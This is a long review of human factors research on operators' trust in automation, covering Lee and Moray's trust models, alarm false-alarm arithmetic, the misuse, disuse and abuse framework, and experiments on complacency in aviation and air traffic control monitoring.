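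*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) describes two process control experiments in which participants could hand a subsystem to automation or, in an equivalent arrangement, to a human partner. Kelly and colleagues report that faults in the automation reduced participants' trust and their self-confidence, and that a run without faults restored both. Trust in a human partner was related to handing over work in the same way as trust in automation, but less strongly. The researchers thought it reasonable for trust in automation to fall so abruptly, since an operator in a dangerous plant may have to act at once.

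Gao and Lee later gave trust and self-confidence their own inertia. In their model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set out, each moves part of the way towards the operator's latest belief about how capable the automation is, or how capable she is by hand:

Trust(n) = (1 − s) Trust(n−1) + s × believed capability of the automation + noise

The operator's preference for automatic control is the difference between the two. If s were 0.43, she would carry over 57 per cent of her earlier trust, as in the 1992 equation. The belief in the middle is new. A fault she never notices leaves her trust unchanged, whereas in the 1992 equation any fault lowers it at once.

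Besides taking over, a doubtful operator can monitor the automation more closely. In the last experiment in Lee's thesis, people checked distrusted controllers more often. Lee also counted how often people looked from each item to each of the others, and found that certain sequences went with poor performance. An operator who keeps returning to a suspect pump may be neglecting the heater, but a plant that is already running badly could also change the order in which people check things.

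### Did distrust cause the takeovers?

The figure of 60.9 to 86.5 per cent is the variance explained by the whole model, including inertia and bias, not by trust alone. If an operator always leaves the heater on automatic, her last choice predicts her next one perfectly, without any need to ask about her trust. Such habits must account for some of the variance explained, but the total does not show how much.

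Patton and Wickens found that the link between trust and use is weak across people. Patton puts the weighted average correlation at 0.15, which means differences in trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in use. The three correlations listed for Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment are negative (−0.23, −0.18 and −0.17), so people who trusted the automation more used it slightly less, if anything. With eighteen participants, even the largest of these correlations could easily be due to chance.

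These results do not refute the 1994 model, which is about the difference between trust and self-confidence. If people who rate the pump highly also rate themselves highly, as the experienced operator did in the earlier example, trust alone may be uncorrelated with use, or negatively correlated with it. The correlations also compare different people, whereas the model describes how each person's choices change with their own ratings.

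Even if trust and manual control were closely linked within each person, the cause would remain uncertain. Lee and Moray controlled the faults, so they had good grounds for saying that faults lowered trust, but they did not control trust itself. Because a fault wastes juice, an operator might take over however much she trusted the pump. The fault could then have caused both her switch to manual control and her low trust rating at the end of the trial.

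Using automation might also affect how much operators trust it. Patton cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust what they depend on because they want it to be trustworthy. Taking over can also preserve distrust, because the operator then sees less of what the automatic controller would have done.

To separate the effect of trust from the effect of the fault, a researcher has to change people's opinion of a machine without changing the machine. Patton describes one such study, by Bowden and colleagues in 2021, which altered how reliable participants thought the automation was. Participants' trust in the automation and their dependence on it rose and fell together, as they do when real reliability changes. Körber's drivers paid less attention after an introduction that encouraged trust, which is also consistent with trust affecting behavior. But both studies told people something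 about the machine, and people could have acted on that information directly, without trust playing a part. Other researchers have found statistically that trust mediates part of the effect of reliability on use. This is consistent with trust as a cause, but it relies on trust ratings that the researchers did not control.

Patton ran three experiments on the comparison between trust and self-confidence. In the first, people managed a simulated warehouse, and those with more trust and less self-confidence used the automation more. Making the job harder changed neither their self-confidence nor their use of the automation, so this result does not count against the model. In the second, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Automation use differed between the easiest and hardest levels, but Patton asked about trust and self-confidence only at the end and could not track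 how they changed between levels. In the third, use depended on how demanding people found the work and on changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence. Workload therefore seems to belong in the model as a separate factor.

Present evidence suggests that trust is one of the causes of reliance, because changing people's beliefs about a machine changes how they use it, even when the machine stays the same. The early experiments alone could not establish this. Lee and See wrote in 2004 that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. They give the example of an operator who trusts a controller and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on.

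### From the pasteurizer to the cockpit

Raeth and Reising wanted a cockpit computer that could estimate how much work a pilot would be willing to hand over and adjust its own share to match. Their 1998 report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory combined the trust equation with the 1994 model and applied them to an imaginary three-hour attack by a single-seat aircraft. An automated aid fails twice, once while the aircraft is over the target area and once as it leaves, and recovers after five minutes each time. No pilot took part, so the results are calculations of what a pilot would do if the model were right.

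The pasteurizer data did not cover most of what a combat mission involves, so they had to make several assumptions:

| Part of the model | In Lee and Moray's work | In the Air Force model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | One trial back | A weighted average of many past moments, fading gradually for experienced pilots and steeply for novices |
| Size of fault | 15 to 35 per cent, codes 1 to 4 | Anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with total failure as code 5 |
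| Danger | None | Limits how far trust can recover |
| Self-confidence | Operators rated it | 100 minus the percentage of danger |
| Length of a step | Six minutes | Twelve seconds |

Raeth and Reising acknowledged that the original data did not support a longer memory, but they added it because they thought danger and experience ought to matter. They weighted danger, past faults and past performance equally in limiting recovery, because they had found no reason to prefer another weighting. They also assumed that pilots notice every fault and judge its size correctly.

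Because code 5 is set at a 100 per cent fault, a complete failure immediately lowers trust by 3.70 points, only a quarter more than the 2.96 points lost after a 35 per cent fault. Lee suggested that code 5 would fit his data better at about 45 per cent. The modellers kept it at 100 because the model had to allow for an aid that stopped working altogether, and they reasoned that pilots would already find an aid with a 35 per cent error nearly worthless.

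In Raeth and Reising's model, danger has two opposing effects on the simulated pilot. It keeps trust from recovering fully, which favours manual control. This is consistent with Victor Riley's finding that people may rely less on unreliable automation when errors would be more serious. But danger also lowers self-confidence, which favours automation. If trust is 60 and danger is 20 per cent, self-confidence is 80 and the comparison favours manual control. At 70 per cent danger, self-confidence falls to 30 and the comparison favours automation. Raeth and Reising had watched an interview with a Hollywood stunt performer who felt calm only during dangerous stunts, and they wondered whether some pilots might gain confidence under threat, but they did not change the model. Moray objected that the danger a pilot perceives is what matters, and noted that many climbers have accidents on the way down,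 when they feel that the worst is over.

In Raeth and Reising's calculations, the experienced pilot left 29 per cent of the work to the automation during the first failure and 14 per cent during the second, while the novice left 41 and 34 per cent. These differences arise largely because they gave the comparison of trust with self-confidence a weight of 0.80 for the experienced pilot and 0.33 for the novice, whose general attitude to automation counted for more. The results therefore illustrate the assumption that experienced pilots act more on their current judgement, but are not evidence for it.

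Lee also pointed out that he had fitted the trust equation to six-minute trials. With a coefficient of 0.570, half of any remaining drop in trust disappears in about seven minutes at the pasteurizer. With the same coefficient and twelve-second steps, the pilot would recover from half of the drop in about fifteen seconds. The longer memory slows this recovery by an amount that depends on how many past moments the modeller includes.

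## How did too little and too much trust become two kinds of error?

Lee and Moray's models predict when an operator will take over from a machine, but they don't show whether that decision is correct. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used "disuse" for neglecting automation and "misuse" for relying on it too much. Disuse was easier to see at first because people who reject a machine often leave evidence, such as a controller in manual mode or tape over a buzzer.

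### Paper mills and silenced alarms

Shoshana Zuboff studied how computers changed people's work. Her 1981 paper, *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, opens with an airline pilot who had won his job through intelligence, strength and stamina, and found that the job had changed. Her 1988 book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, described pulp and paper mills where workers now dealt with the process through computers. Some operators rejected the automatic controllers, so the mills lost part of the benefit.

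One operator told Zuboff that he used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of its fire, and that he felt uncomfortable away from these cues. An operator like him might reject an automatic controller even if he doesn't believe it works badly, because he has lost the evidence he would have used to judge it and can't yet learn as much from numbers on a screen.

Lee and See report that Zuboff found more trust and acceptance among operators who had already worked with computers. Experience seems to have helped, but it may not account for the whole difference, because workers who disliked computers may have avoided the computerised jobs. Zuboff described trust that began with trial and error, then rested on an understanding of the technology, and finally became faith. Muir predicted roughly this order, but she and Moray found the reverse in the laboratory.

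Zuboff also described workers rebelling against automatic doors at a bleach plant. The control room had an air lock with two sets of doors, and workers were supposed to wait for one set to close before opening the other. Many instead forced the doors apart with their hands and shoulders, until the doors no longer closed tightly. Impatience was enough to make them do this, whether or not they distrusted the doors. Burton-Jones suggests in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* that Zuboff's book offers more than information systems researchers have drawn from it. Trust researchers may have missed some of it too. The book's subtitle is *The Future of Work and Power*, and a worker may resist an automatic controller because it gives managers knowledge that used to be his, which a trust questionnaire would not detect.

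The other early evidence came from alarms. In January 1987, a Conrail locomotive crew ran past signals near Baltimore into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and sixteen people died. Someone had taped over the whistle in the Conrail cab that should have warned the crew. The crew had also been smoking marijuana, so the tape alone can't explain the accident. But the psychologist Robert Sorkin saw a wider problem, and in 1988 he published a letter in an acoustics journal titled *Why are people turning off our alarms?* He argued that people silence alarms that keep sounding when nothing is wrong.

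Later experiments showed a milder form of the same reaction. According to Lee and See, people responded more slowly to warnings after experiencing false alarms. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller could counteract this with a rumor that the false-alarm rate was lower than it really was. People who began with an unreliable system also trusted and used it less even after it improved, so an engineer who corrects an oversensitive alarm a month after installing it may not regain the operators' trust.

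### Two detectors in series

Sorkin had already worked out part of the theory with the engineer David Woods. They used signal detection theory, which was also the source of the graph Sheridan had proposed using to separate a person's accuracy from her confidence. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out that signal detection theory applies equally to a person, a machine, or the two together, so all three can be measured in the same way. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied it to a person who examines a process when an alarm alerts her, as pilots and control-room operators do.

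The alarm compares a noisy reading with a threshold and sounds if the reading is higher. The person then looks at the data, decides whether the alarm is right, and acts. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms. Designers usually chose the threshold that best balanced the two for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best performance from the person and alarm together, because their joint performance depends on how the threshold interacts with the person's way of monitoring.

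The rarity of faults makes the problem worse. The following figures are an illustration, not data from any plant. Suppose that there is a fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and that the alarm catches 99 per cent of faults and sounds falsely on 1 per cent of the checks without one. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults and 99,900 normal readings:

Real alarms: 0.99 × 100 = 99

False alarms: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

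Share of alarms that are real: 99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9 per cent

An alarm that is 99 per cent accurate by either measure is therefore wrong ten out of every eleven times it sounds. The overall frequency of faults, called the base rate, is so low here that the 1 per cent of normal readings that set off the alarm outnumber all the faults.

Ignoring such an alarm can be sensible. If investigating takes ten minutes and a missed fault wastes an hour, the operator spends ten minutes to save about five on average. Investigating is worthwhile only if missing a fault would do more than about eleven times as much harm as losing the time it takes to check. A fire or a collision easily would, but a slightly overfull tank may not.

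A stricter threshold can help even though the alarm then misses more faults. The table compares two settings of the same alarm, using the theory's standard assumption that readings follow bell curves. The share of alarms that the operator investigates is invented, and it is higher for the stricter setting because she gets fewer false alarms.

| In 100,000 checks with 100 faults | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
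|---|---|---|
| Faults that set off the alarm | 99 | 95 |
| False alarms | 999 | 131 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Share that she investigates | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Investigations | About 549 | About 204 |
| Faults that she investigates | About 50 | About 86 |

With the stricter setting, the operator investigates far more of the faults with less than half the work. An operator with nothing else to do might investigate every alarm, and she would do better with the sensitive setting, catching 99 faults rather than 95. Sorkin and Woods therefore advised designers to set the alarm according to the operator's workload, and they expected large gains from this.

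They also found that the pair may be limited to a narrow range of detection and error rates. One reason, shown in the table, is that an operator who looks only when the alarm sounds cannot find the five faults that the stricter setting misses, however careful she is. Another is that she and the alarm often rely on some of the same information. If a sticking float causes false readings in both the alarm and her screen, her second opinion adds little, and she may confirm a false alarm with great confidence.

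An operator can also be wrong about an alarm's silence. Lee and See describe Joachim Meyer's distinction between complying with a warning, or acting because it sounds, and relying on a monitor, or assuming that all is well until it indicates otherwise. With the sensitive setting in the illustration, a fault is present in only 1 of the 98,902 silent checks. An operator could reasonably ignore many of this alarm's warnings and still trust its silence almost completely, so a single rating of her trust in the alarm would not show both judgements.

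Kelly and colleagues distinguish a false alarm, which sounds for no apparent reason, from a nuisance alert, which is technically correct but useless. A more accurate sensor would still produce nuisance alerts, such as a conflict alert that sounds after an air traffic controller has already turned one of the aircraft away. Stanton (1994) makes a related criticism in *Alarm initiated activities*, that industrial alarms appear to emphasise the detection of a single event over its meaning for the operator's task.

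Parasuraman and Riley traced many false alarms to designers who ignored the base rate when they balanced false alarms against misses. They also favoured "likelihood alarms", which show how probable a fault is. In the illustration, the alarm could show an amber light for a reading between the sensitive and stricter thresholds, and a red light for a reading above the stricter one. About 42 per cent of red lights would signal real faults, but only about 4 of some 870 amber lights would. The operator could respond to red lights at once and check amber lights when less busy.

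*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* starts from the observation that users tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help them. The researchers gave participants an aid that offered a yes-or-no judgement with an estimate of its certainty, then compared the results with models of how well a person and an aid could combine their information. Unlike a count of ignored alarms, this comparison can show that people lose accuracy by neglecting an aid.

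### What Riley's participants relied on

In 1989, Riley proposed a general model of systems in which either the person or the machine can take the initiative, and in the 1990s he tested parts of it. His participants classified characters on a screen as letters or digits while doing a second task. They could classify the characters by hand or leave them to an automatic aid that sometimes failed. Lee and See class such tasks as having no direct connection to real systems, but the simple task let Riley control when the aid worked.

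One study compared students with pilots, who were used to automation. The pilots trusted and relied on the aid more, while the students tended to be more confident in themselves and more inclined to do the work by hand. This agrees with Lee and Moray's comparison between trust and self-confidence. The researchers attributed the difference to the pilots' familiarity with automation, although pilots differ from students in many other ways, including age, training and the behavior airlines expect of them.

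Riley also found that people would rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. This can be sensible, as with the tank controller that always overfills by the same amount, but someone who scored reliance only by whether the automation was working would call it misuse.

Parasuraman and Riley cite two studies that found no relationship between people's stated attitudes to automation and how much they relied on it. But someone who likes computers may still doubt a particular machine, so these results are mainly evidence against using a general questionnaire to predict reliance.

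Operators often said they used automation because their workload was heavy, but making a laboratory task harder frequently failed to change how much people used it. One possible explanation is what Parasuraman and Riley call cognitive overhead, the effort of deciding whether and how to use an aid. If an aid saves eight seconds of work but takes ten seconds of thought to set up, a busy operator does better without it, however much she trusts it. Patton later found that use depended on how demanding people felt the work to be, which suggests that researchers may also have been varying the wrong kind of difficulty.

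Parasuraman and Riley concluded that trust, workload and risk can all influence the use of automation, but that interactions between these factors and large differences between people make use hard to predict. This conclusion is more modest than the high explained variance in Lee's thesis might suggest. Those figures came from models that included each operator's own habits and bias, which engineers don't know when they design for operators they haven't met.

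### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The 1997 paper grouped these findings under four headings. Use means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off, so the flight crews who turned off their autopilots to keep up their skills were users in this sense. Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation, and the taped whistle in the Conrail cab is a clear example.

Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead operators to monitor it inadequately or make biased decisions, such as following a wrong instruction because it came from a computer. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Massachusetts after sailing off course for a day or more. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose, and the navigation unit had switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot steered by those estimates, and the officers did not intervene.

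Automation abuse occurs when designers automate functions, or managers introduce automation, without due regard for the effects on human performance. In January 1996, a Washington Metro train slid past its last stop, near Gaithersburg, Maryland, during a snowstorm and hit a parked train, killing the operator. The managers had a policy of refusing manual control in bad weather. In such a case, the automation carries out the manager's decision even when the operator can see that it is wrong, and the operator cannot change it.

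Much of this was familiar by the end of the 1980s. Wood's novices had chosen a computer although they could do better by hand, which would now count as misuse. Wiener and Curry had advised designers to keep false alarms within acceptable limits because too many affect how people behave. Muir had classified cases by the operator's trust and the machine's quality, and two of her four categories were the errors of trusting a poor machine and distrusting a good one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had anticipated the idea of abuse in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where she wrote that designers who try to remove operators still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate.

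Parasuraman and Riley added a common vocabulary of misuse, disuse and abuse. They argued that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse because it leaves the operator only the tasks that the automation doesn't do. They drew their cases from aviation, manufacturing, ground transport and medicine. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) noted that recent research of this kind assumed the same general principles apply across fields. That assumption is easier to defend for arguments about base rates, which rest on arithmetic, than for Riley's findings about pilots and students.

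### Can anyone recognise misuse before the accident?

"Misuse" is a judgement as well as a description, and people usually make it after something has gone wrong. If an operator is right in 90 per cent of cases on her own and an aid is right in 97 per cent, always following the aid over 1,000 cases reduces her mistakes from 100 to 30. An investigator who examines one of those 30 finds an operator who accepted bad advice, and may call it misuse. The same problem arises with disuse, because an operator who ignores the alarm in the earlier illustration is right ten times out of eleven, but investigators examine only the eleventh case.

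This difficulty remains in Lee and See's definitions. They define misuse as a failure that results when someone unknowingly breaks an assumption the automation depends on, and so relies on it when she should not. An operator who relies on a bad machine and gets lucky causes no failure, though her reliance may be as unwise as that of a colleague whose machine broke down. Elsewhere they accept that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong, which separates the quality of the decision from its result.

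Judging an operator's reliance without hindsight would mean considering what she could have known at the time, and whether relying on the machine then had a better expected result than her alternatives. Researchers can do this in an experiment because they set the failure rate and the rewards. After a real accident, the failure rate is often unknown. Investigators can't use a standard level of reliability instead. Lee and See report that estimates of the reliability below which trust falls quickly range from 60 to 90 per cent, depending on the system, and they conclude that no single level leads to disuse.

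An observer can sometimes identify misuse before an accident, if a professional standard already says what checking the job requires. The *Royal Majesty* carried a second navigation system, and good practice at sea is to compare one source of position with another. An inspector on any earlier voyage could have seen that the officers were not doing this, without knowing that the cable would come loose. Deciding how much checking is enough is much harder, and it became the central question in the dispute over complacency.

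### The designer's share

Misuse and disuse are both things that operators do, so an analysis that uses only these two terms will blame operators. Parasuraman and Riley addressed this problem with another category, abuse, which includes designers' decisions. They argued that automation moves some human error from the operator to the designer rather than removing it. For example, a designer may use a sensor in the landing gear to stop pilots from operating certain brakes in the air. If the sensor fails to register that the aircraft has landed, the automation stops the pilot from using those brakes when they are needed.

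Norman (1990), in *The "problem" of automation*, had already argued that accidents came from designs with poor feedback and interaction, not from too much automation. In 1985 an outer engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and then the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. A human co-pilot who had to hold the controls further and further to one side would probably have mentioned it. Norman wanted designers to assume that errors will happen and to make machines give continual feedback.

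An investigator could classify the 747 incident as misuse, because the crew left the flying to the autopilot, or as abuse, because the autopilot masked a growing problem. The *Royal Majesty* case could also be classified either way, because the navigation unit marked its change of method only with small letters on a display. The categories overlap, and choosing one does not determine who was responsible. Parasuraman and Riley's causal claim is more useful here than their definitions, because investigators can use it to trace the operator's mistake to the decisions that made it likely.

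Abuse needs a separate test. Like "overreliance", "without due regard" can be a judgment made in hindsight, and a designer who sets a fire alarm to be very sensitive has certainly thought about safety. But with alarms, a critic can make the charge in advance, because anyone who knows roughly how rare the fault is can calculate before installation that nine in ten alarms will be false. A designer who skips that calculation has neglected something she could have known, whether or not an operator later tapes over the alarm.

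A more basic objection is that all this treats the operator as a component with two ways to fail. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) trace the field's difficulties to a widely shared view of people as parts of work systems, an analogy with machinery that they follow back to the eighteenth century and earlier. Sorkin and Woods's model is open to this objection because it represents the operator as a second detector. It leaves out what the mill workers cared about, such as the sound of the boiler and who controlled the work. But the practical advice drawn from the model was to change the alarm to suit the person, so an analysis can treat people as components without blaming them when the system fails.

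### Appropriate reliance

Lee and See (2004) kept the words "misuse" and "disuse" but treated both as examples of inappropriate reliance. Design should therefore aim for "appropriate reliance", a phrase from their review's subtitle, and not simply for more trust. They gave less attention to abuse as a category, but covered most of it in their advice that designers show operators what the automation is for, how it works and how well it has performed.

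An operator whose average trust matches a machine's average quality can still trust it too much or too little at a given moment. Lee and See added the idea of specificity. Trust has high functional specificity if it distinguishes between the parts or modes of a system, and high temporal specificity if it follows changes in the machine's capability from moment to moment. Suppose a ship's navigation unit is excellent with a satellite signal and poor without one. An officer whose trust reflects the unit's average performance over the year will trust it slightly too little on most days and far too much when a loose cable cuts off the signal. She needs a clear indication that the unit has changed its method, which a general lesson about trusting computers less would not provide.

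Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is more graded than the four headings imply. The railway signallers who set one route by hand and left the rest to the program were relying on it partially. Small differences in initial trust can still grow, because an operator who takes over from a pump controller learns little more about it, while a slightly more trusting colleague leaves it on and watches it work. Alarms differ because an operator who ignores one can still hear whether it has improved, unless she has taped over it.

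## Do people watch reliable automation less carefully?

Parasuraman and Riley counted poor monitoring as a kind of misuse. Pilots and accident investigators already called it complacency in the 1970s, well before psychologists tried to produce the effect in a laboratory. Investigators could establish from accident reports that a crew had missed something, but experiments were needed to find out whether crews miss things because their automation is so reliable.

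### A word from accident reports

In 1976 NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, gives the system's definition of complacency: "self-satisfaction" that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition combines a feeling, a belief and a behavior. A complacent pilot is content with how the flight is going, assumes without good reason that the autopilot is holding the right altitude, and stops checking the altimeter.

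After a crash, an investigator can often establish that the pilot missed a change in altitude, but not what she felt at the time. It is also hard to judge whether she was justified in assuming that the autopilot was working properly, because that depends on how often such an autopilot fails and what else she had to do.

The standard example is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which descended into the ground near Miami on 29 December 1972 while its crew dealt with a landing-gear light. Bolman's *Aviation Accidents and the 'Theory of the Situation'* counts 99 people killed and 77 injured. The night was clear, and the crew could easily have read their altitude from the instruments, but they apparently assumed that someone or something was monitoring it. Bolman explained such accidents by the crew's "theory of the situation", their beliefs at the time about what was happening and what they should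 do. The Miami crew focused so heavily on the light that they missed information contradicting their theory. Under this explanation, they could have made the mistake without being self-satisfied or thinking about the autopilot at all.

Gawron uses the same crash to illustrate distraction. She describes a 1996 analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents reported to the NASA system between 1986 and 1992. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Jones and Endsley counted overreliance on automation separately. Gawron's companion review, *Is Something Wrong?* (2019), cites the crash as a case of tunnel vision. Because the crash fits three explanations, it is weak evidence for any one of them. The explanations can also be true together, because a crew that trusts its autopilot may feel free to give a faulty light its full attention.

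Some failures are hard to see. Gawron describes a 1968 study by Vreuls and colleagues, who made autopilots fail during simulated final approaches. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures (18 per cent) in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 (2 per cent) in which it slowly steered off course. They had no reason to be more complacent about one kind of failure than the other, so the difference probably reflects how visible the failures were. A warning light reduced the number of misses.

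Wiener and Curry warned in 1980 that crews who rely on automation may become less alert and worse at catching its rare failures, a concern that became familiar in aviation. A year later, Wiener used the title of a talk at a Denver safety seminar to ask whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, report Wiener's view that nobody understood well how complacency develops or affects performance.

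*Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, credits Wiener's paper with a passage that lists experience, training and knowledge among the causes of complacency, although these should prevent accidents. If so, an investigator can blame inexperience when a new crew crashes and complacency when a veteran crew does, and no accident could count against the theory. The explanation can also be circular. An investigator says that a crew failed to check the altimeter because they were complacent, but the only evidence of their complacency may be that they failed to check it.

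The word "complacency" is still popular. The consultancy Aerossurance describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005, in which "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, appearing in 75 per cent of cases. Aerossurance warns that the figure may partly reflect how convenient investigators found the label.

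### Why a good operator might stop looking

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She based this on vigilance experiments, in which people watch for rare signals. Because of this limit, designers have to fit an alarm to catch unlikely faults, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

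Her two reasons lead to different predictions. If operators are tired or bored, their attention should decline during a shift whether or not the machine is reliable, and it should recover after a break. If they have learned that the machine is reliable, even a well-rested operator may neglect it because it ran well all last year. Only the second reason resembles complacency as pilots use the word. A researcher who wants to tell the two apart needs a comparison group that watches the same display for just as long but without reliable automation.

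Bainbridge also doubted the usual remedies. Managers can make an operator write down readings every hour, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Vigilance researchers often suggested adding more signals, but she thought making the computer fail more often to provide them would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. She preferred automation that fails obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

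### Watching a machine and working it

Wiener and Curry asked whether people detect a system's failures better when they only monitor it or when they operate it. Researchers had already published conflicting answers. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, describe an experiment by Young in which people who watched someone else steer took two to five times as long to notice a change in the controls as those steering. But Ephrath found that in simulated landings, monitors noticed failures sooner than operators and missed fewer of them.

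Wickens and Kessel asked five student pilots to keep a cursor on a target that moved around a screen. The position of the control stick normally affected mainly the cursor's speed. When the system failed, it suddenly affected mainly the cursor's acceleration, so holding the stick to one side made the cursor move faster and faster. The weights given to speed and acceleration changed from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.1 and 0.9. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change, and if they missed it, the system went back to normal after six seconds. In half of the trials, an autopilot did the steering and the students only watched.

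With no other task, the students caught an average of about 69 per cent of the failures when they watched and 48 per cent when they steered. But when they watched, they took longer to respond and gave slightly more false alarms. Taking false alarms into account, Wickens and Kessel concluded that people who steered were faster and only slightly less accurate.

Each student had done both jobs, so what he learned by steering could have helped him monitor. Kessel and Wickens avoided this problem in *The Internal Model* by dividing eighteen men into three groups. One group steered and then monitored, for three days each, another did the reverse, and the last monitored throughout. This time, the men who steered were both faster and more accurate. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, their advantage over the monitors was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment.

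*The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) emphasised what happened when people switched between steering and monitoring. Men who had already steered became better monitors than men who had not, but practice at monitoring did little to help anyone who later had to steer. This supports Bainbridge's suspicion that automated plants were still benefiting from the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

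Kessel and Wickens thought that people who steered noticed failures partly through the feel of their own hand movements as they adjusted to the change. To test this, they used a joystick that offered no resistance and expected detection to get worse, but Gawron reports that it did not. The evidence that steering helps people detect failures is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it helps.

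That advantage also depends on the task. Gawron describes an experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft. They missed some failures in the direction of flight they were controlling by hand, but none in a direction the autopilot was controlling. In 1981 William Rouse tried to reconcile the two sets of results by suggesting that controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them useful cues and enough time to use them, and otherwise only adds work. His explanation fits both sets, since landing an aircraft in wind is much more demanding than following a target with a cursor, but the two kinds of experiment differed in too many other ways to prove it.

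None of these experiments tested complacency directly. In Kessel and Wickens's task, the automation failed about every thirty seconds, and the participants who monitored it knew this. They had not seen it perform well for long enough to become careless, so the results show only that people can lose useful information when they hand over the controls.

### Looking for complacency on a radar screen

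Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone, who worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, were planning for a time when computers would do most routine air traffic control. In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's) on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring* (1982), they described complacency as a feeling of security that comes from a system that runs smoothly without much help. They asked sixteen experienced controllers to watch a simulated radar display for two hours and press a button whenever an aircraft's altitude went outside set limits. Half then corrected the altitude themselves. The others left the correction to a computer and were to step in only if it failed, which it never did.

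Controllers with the computer seemed a little slower to notice wrong altitudes, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. One person in each group missed a single signal. The design gave controllers little opportunity to show complacency, because the computer only corrected wrong altitudes and both groups had to find every one themselves. Even a controller who trusted the computer completely had to keep searching the screen.

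Detection in the experiment slowed only in the last half hour, which suggests that Bainbridge's limit of about thirty minutes is too strict for trained people. But a signal appeared about every three minutes, so the display was busier than the ones she had in mind. The controllers, who averaged more than ten years of experience, were also faster than students and missed fewer signals, so experience evidently does not always make people careless.

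Thackray and Touchstone's 1989 experiment was a better test because the computer did the detecting. Forty students watched sixteen aircraft move along two flight paths, again for two hours. They had to report any two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude, which meant comparing the figures beside each aircraft. They also had to report any aircraft whose altitude had changed to three Xs, which was easy to see. For half the students, an automatic aid announced most of the matching altitudes. The researchers warned these students that the aid would miss a few matches and that catching them was an important part of the job.

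The aid announced 22 of the 24 matching pairs, or 92 per cent. It missed one pair early in the session and another near the end. The other students had to find the same two pairs, but had no help with the rest.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find the first pair | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Average time to find the last pair | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |
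| Pairs found, out of 40 | 35 | 36 |

Thackray and Touchstone expected the aid to make students less alert, and expected this effect to grow during the session. Students with and without the aid found almost the same number of pairs and gave similar ratings for effort and attention. Those with the aid took twice as long as the others to find the first pair it missed, but by the end of the session the difference was small enough to be chance.

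The gap closed mainly because the students without the aid became slower, probably from fatigue. The average time of the students with the aid hardly changed between the first and last pairs, so there is little evidence that the first miss taught them to watch the aid more closely. The miss may still have kept them from slowing down too, but the experiment cannot show this, because every student with the aid experienced it.

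The similar detection rates are also weaker evidence against complacency than they look. All the misses came from the last pair, which five of twenty students missed with the aid and four of twenty without it. With groups this small, a real difference of twenty percentage points could easily go undetected. Times to find the first pair also varied almost three times as much with the aid as without it. Some students took very long, so the aid may have made a few people careless and had little effect on the rest.

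Thackray and Touchstone did not claim to have ruled out complacency. They pointed out that the students took their role as backup seriously and that two hours is a short time. They thought it might take long field studies to learn how controllers would respond to automation that rarely failed.

### The effect appears

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target aligned by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

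The researchers defined reliability as the percentage of malfunctions that the automation detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, participants with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the automation's failures than those with changing reliability.

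In a second comparison, participants only had to monitor the automation. They caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability stayed constant or changed. The decline in the first comparison therefore appeared only when participants had other work, and was not simply because people cannot watch a screen for long.

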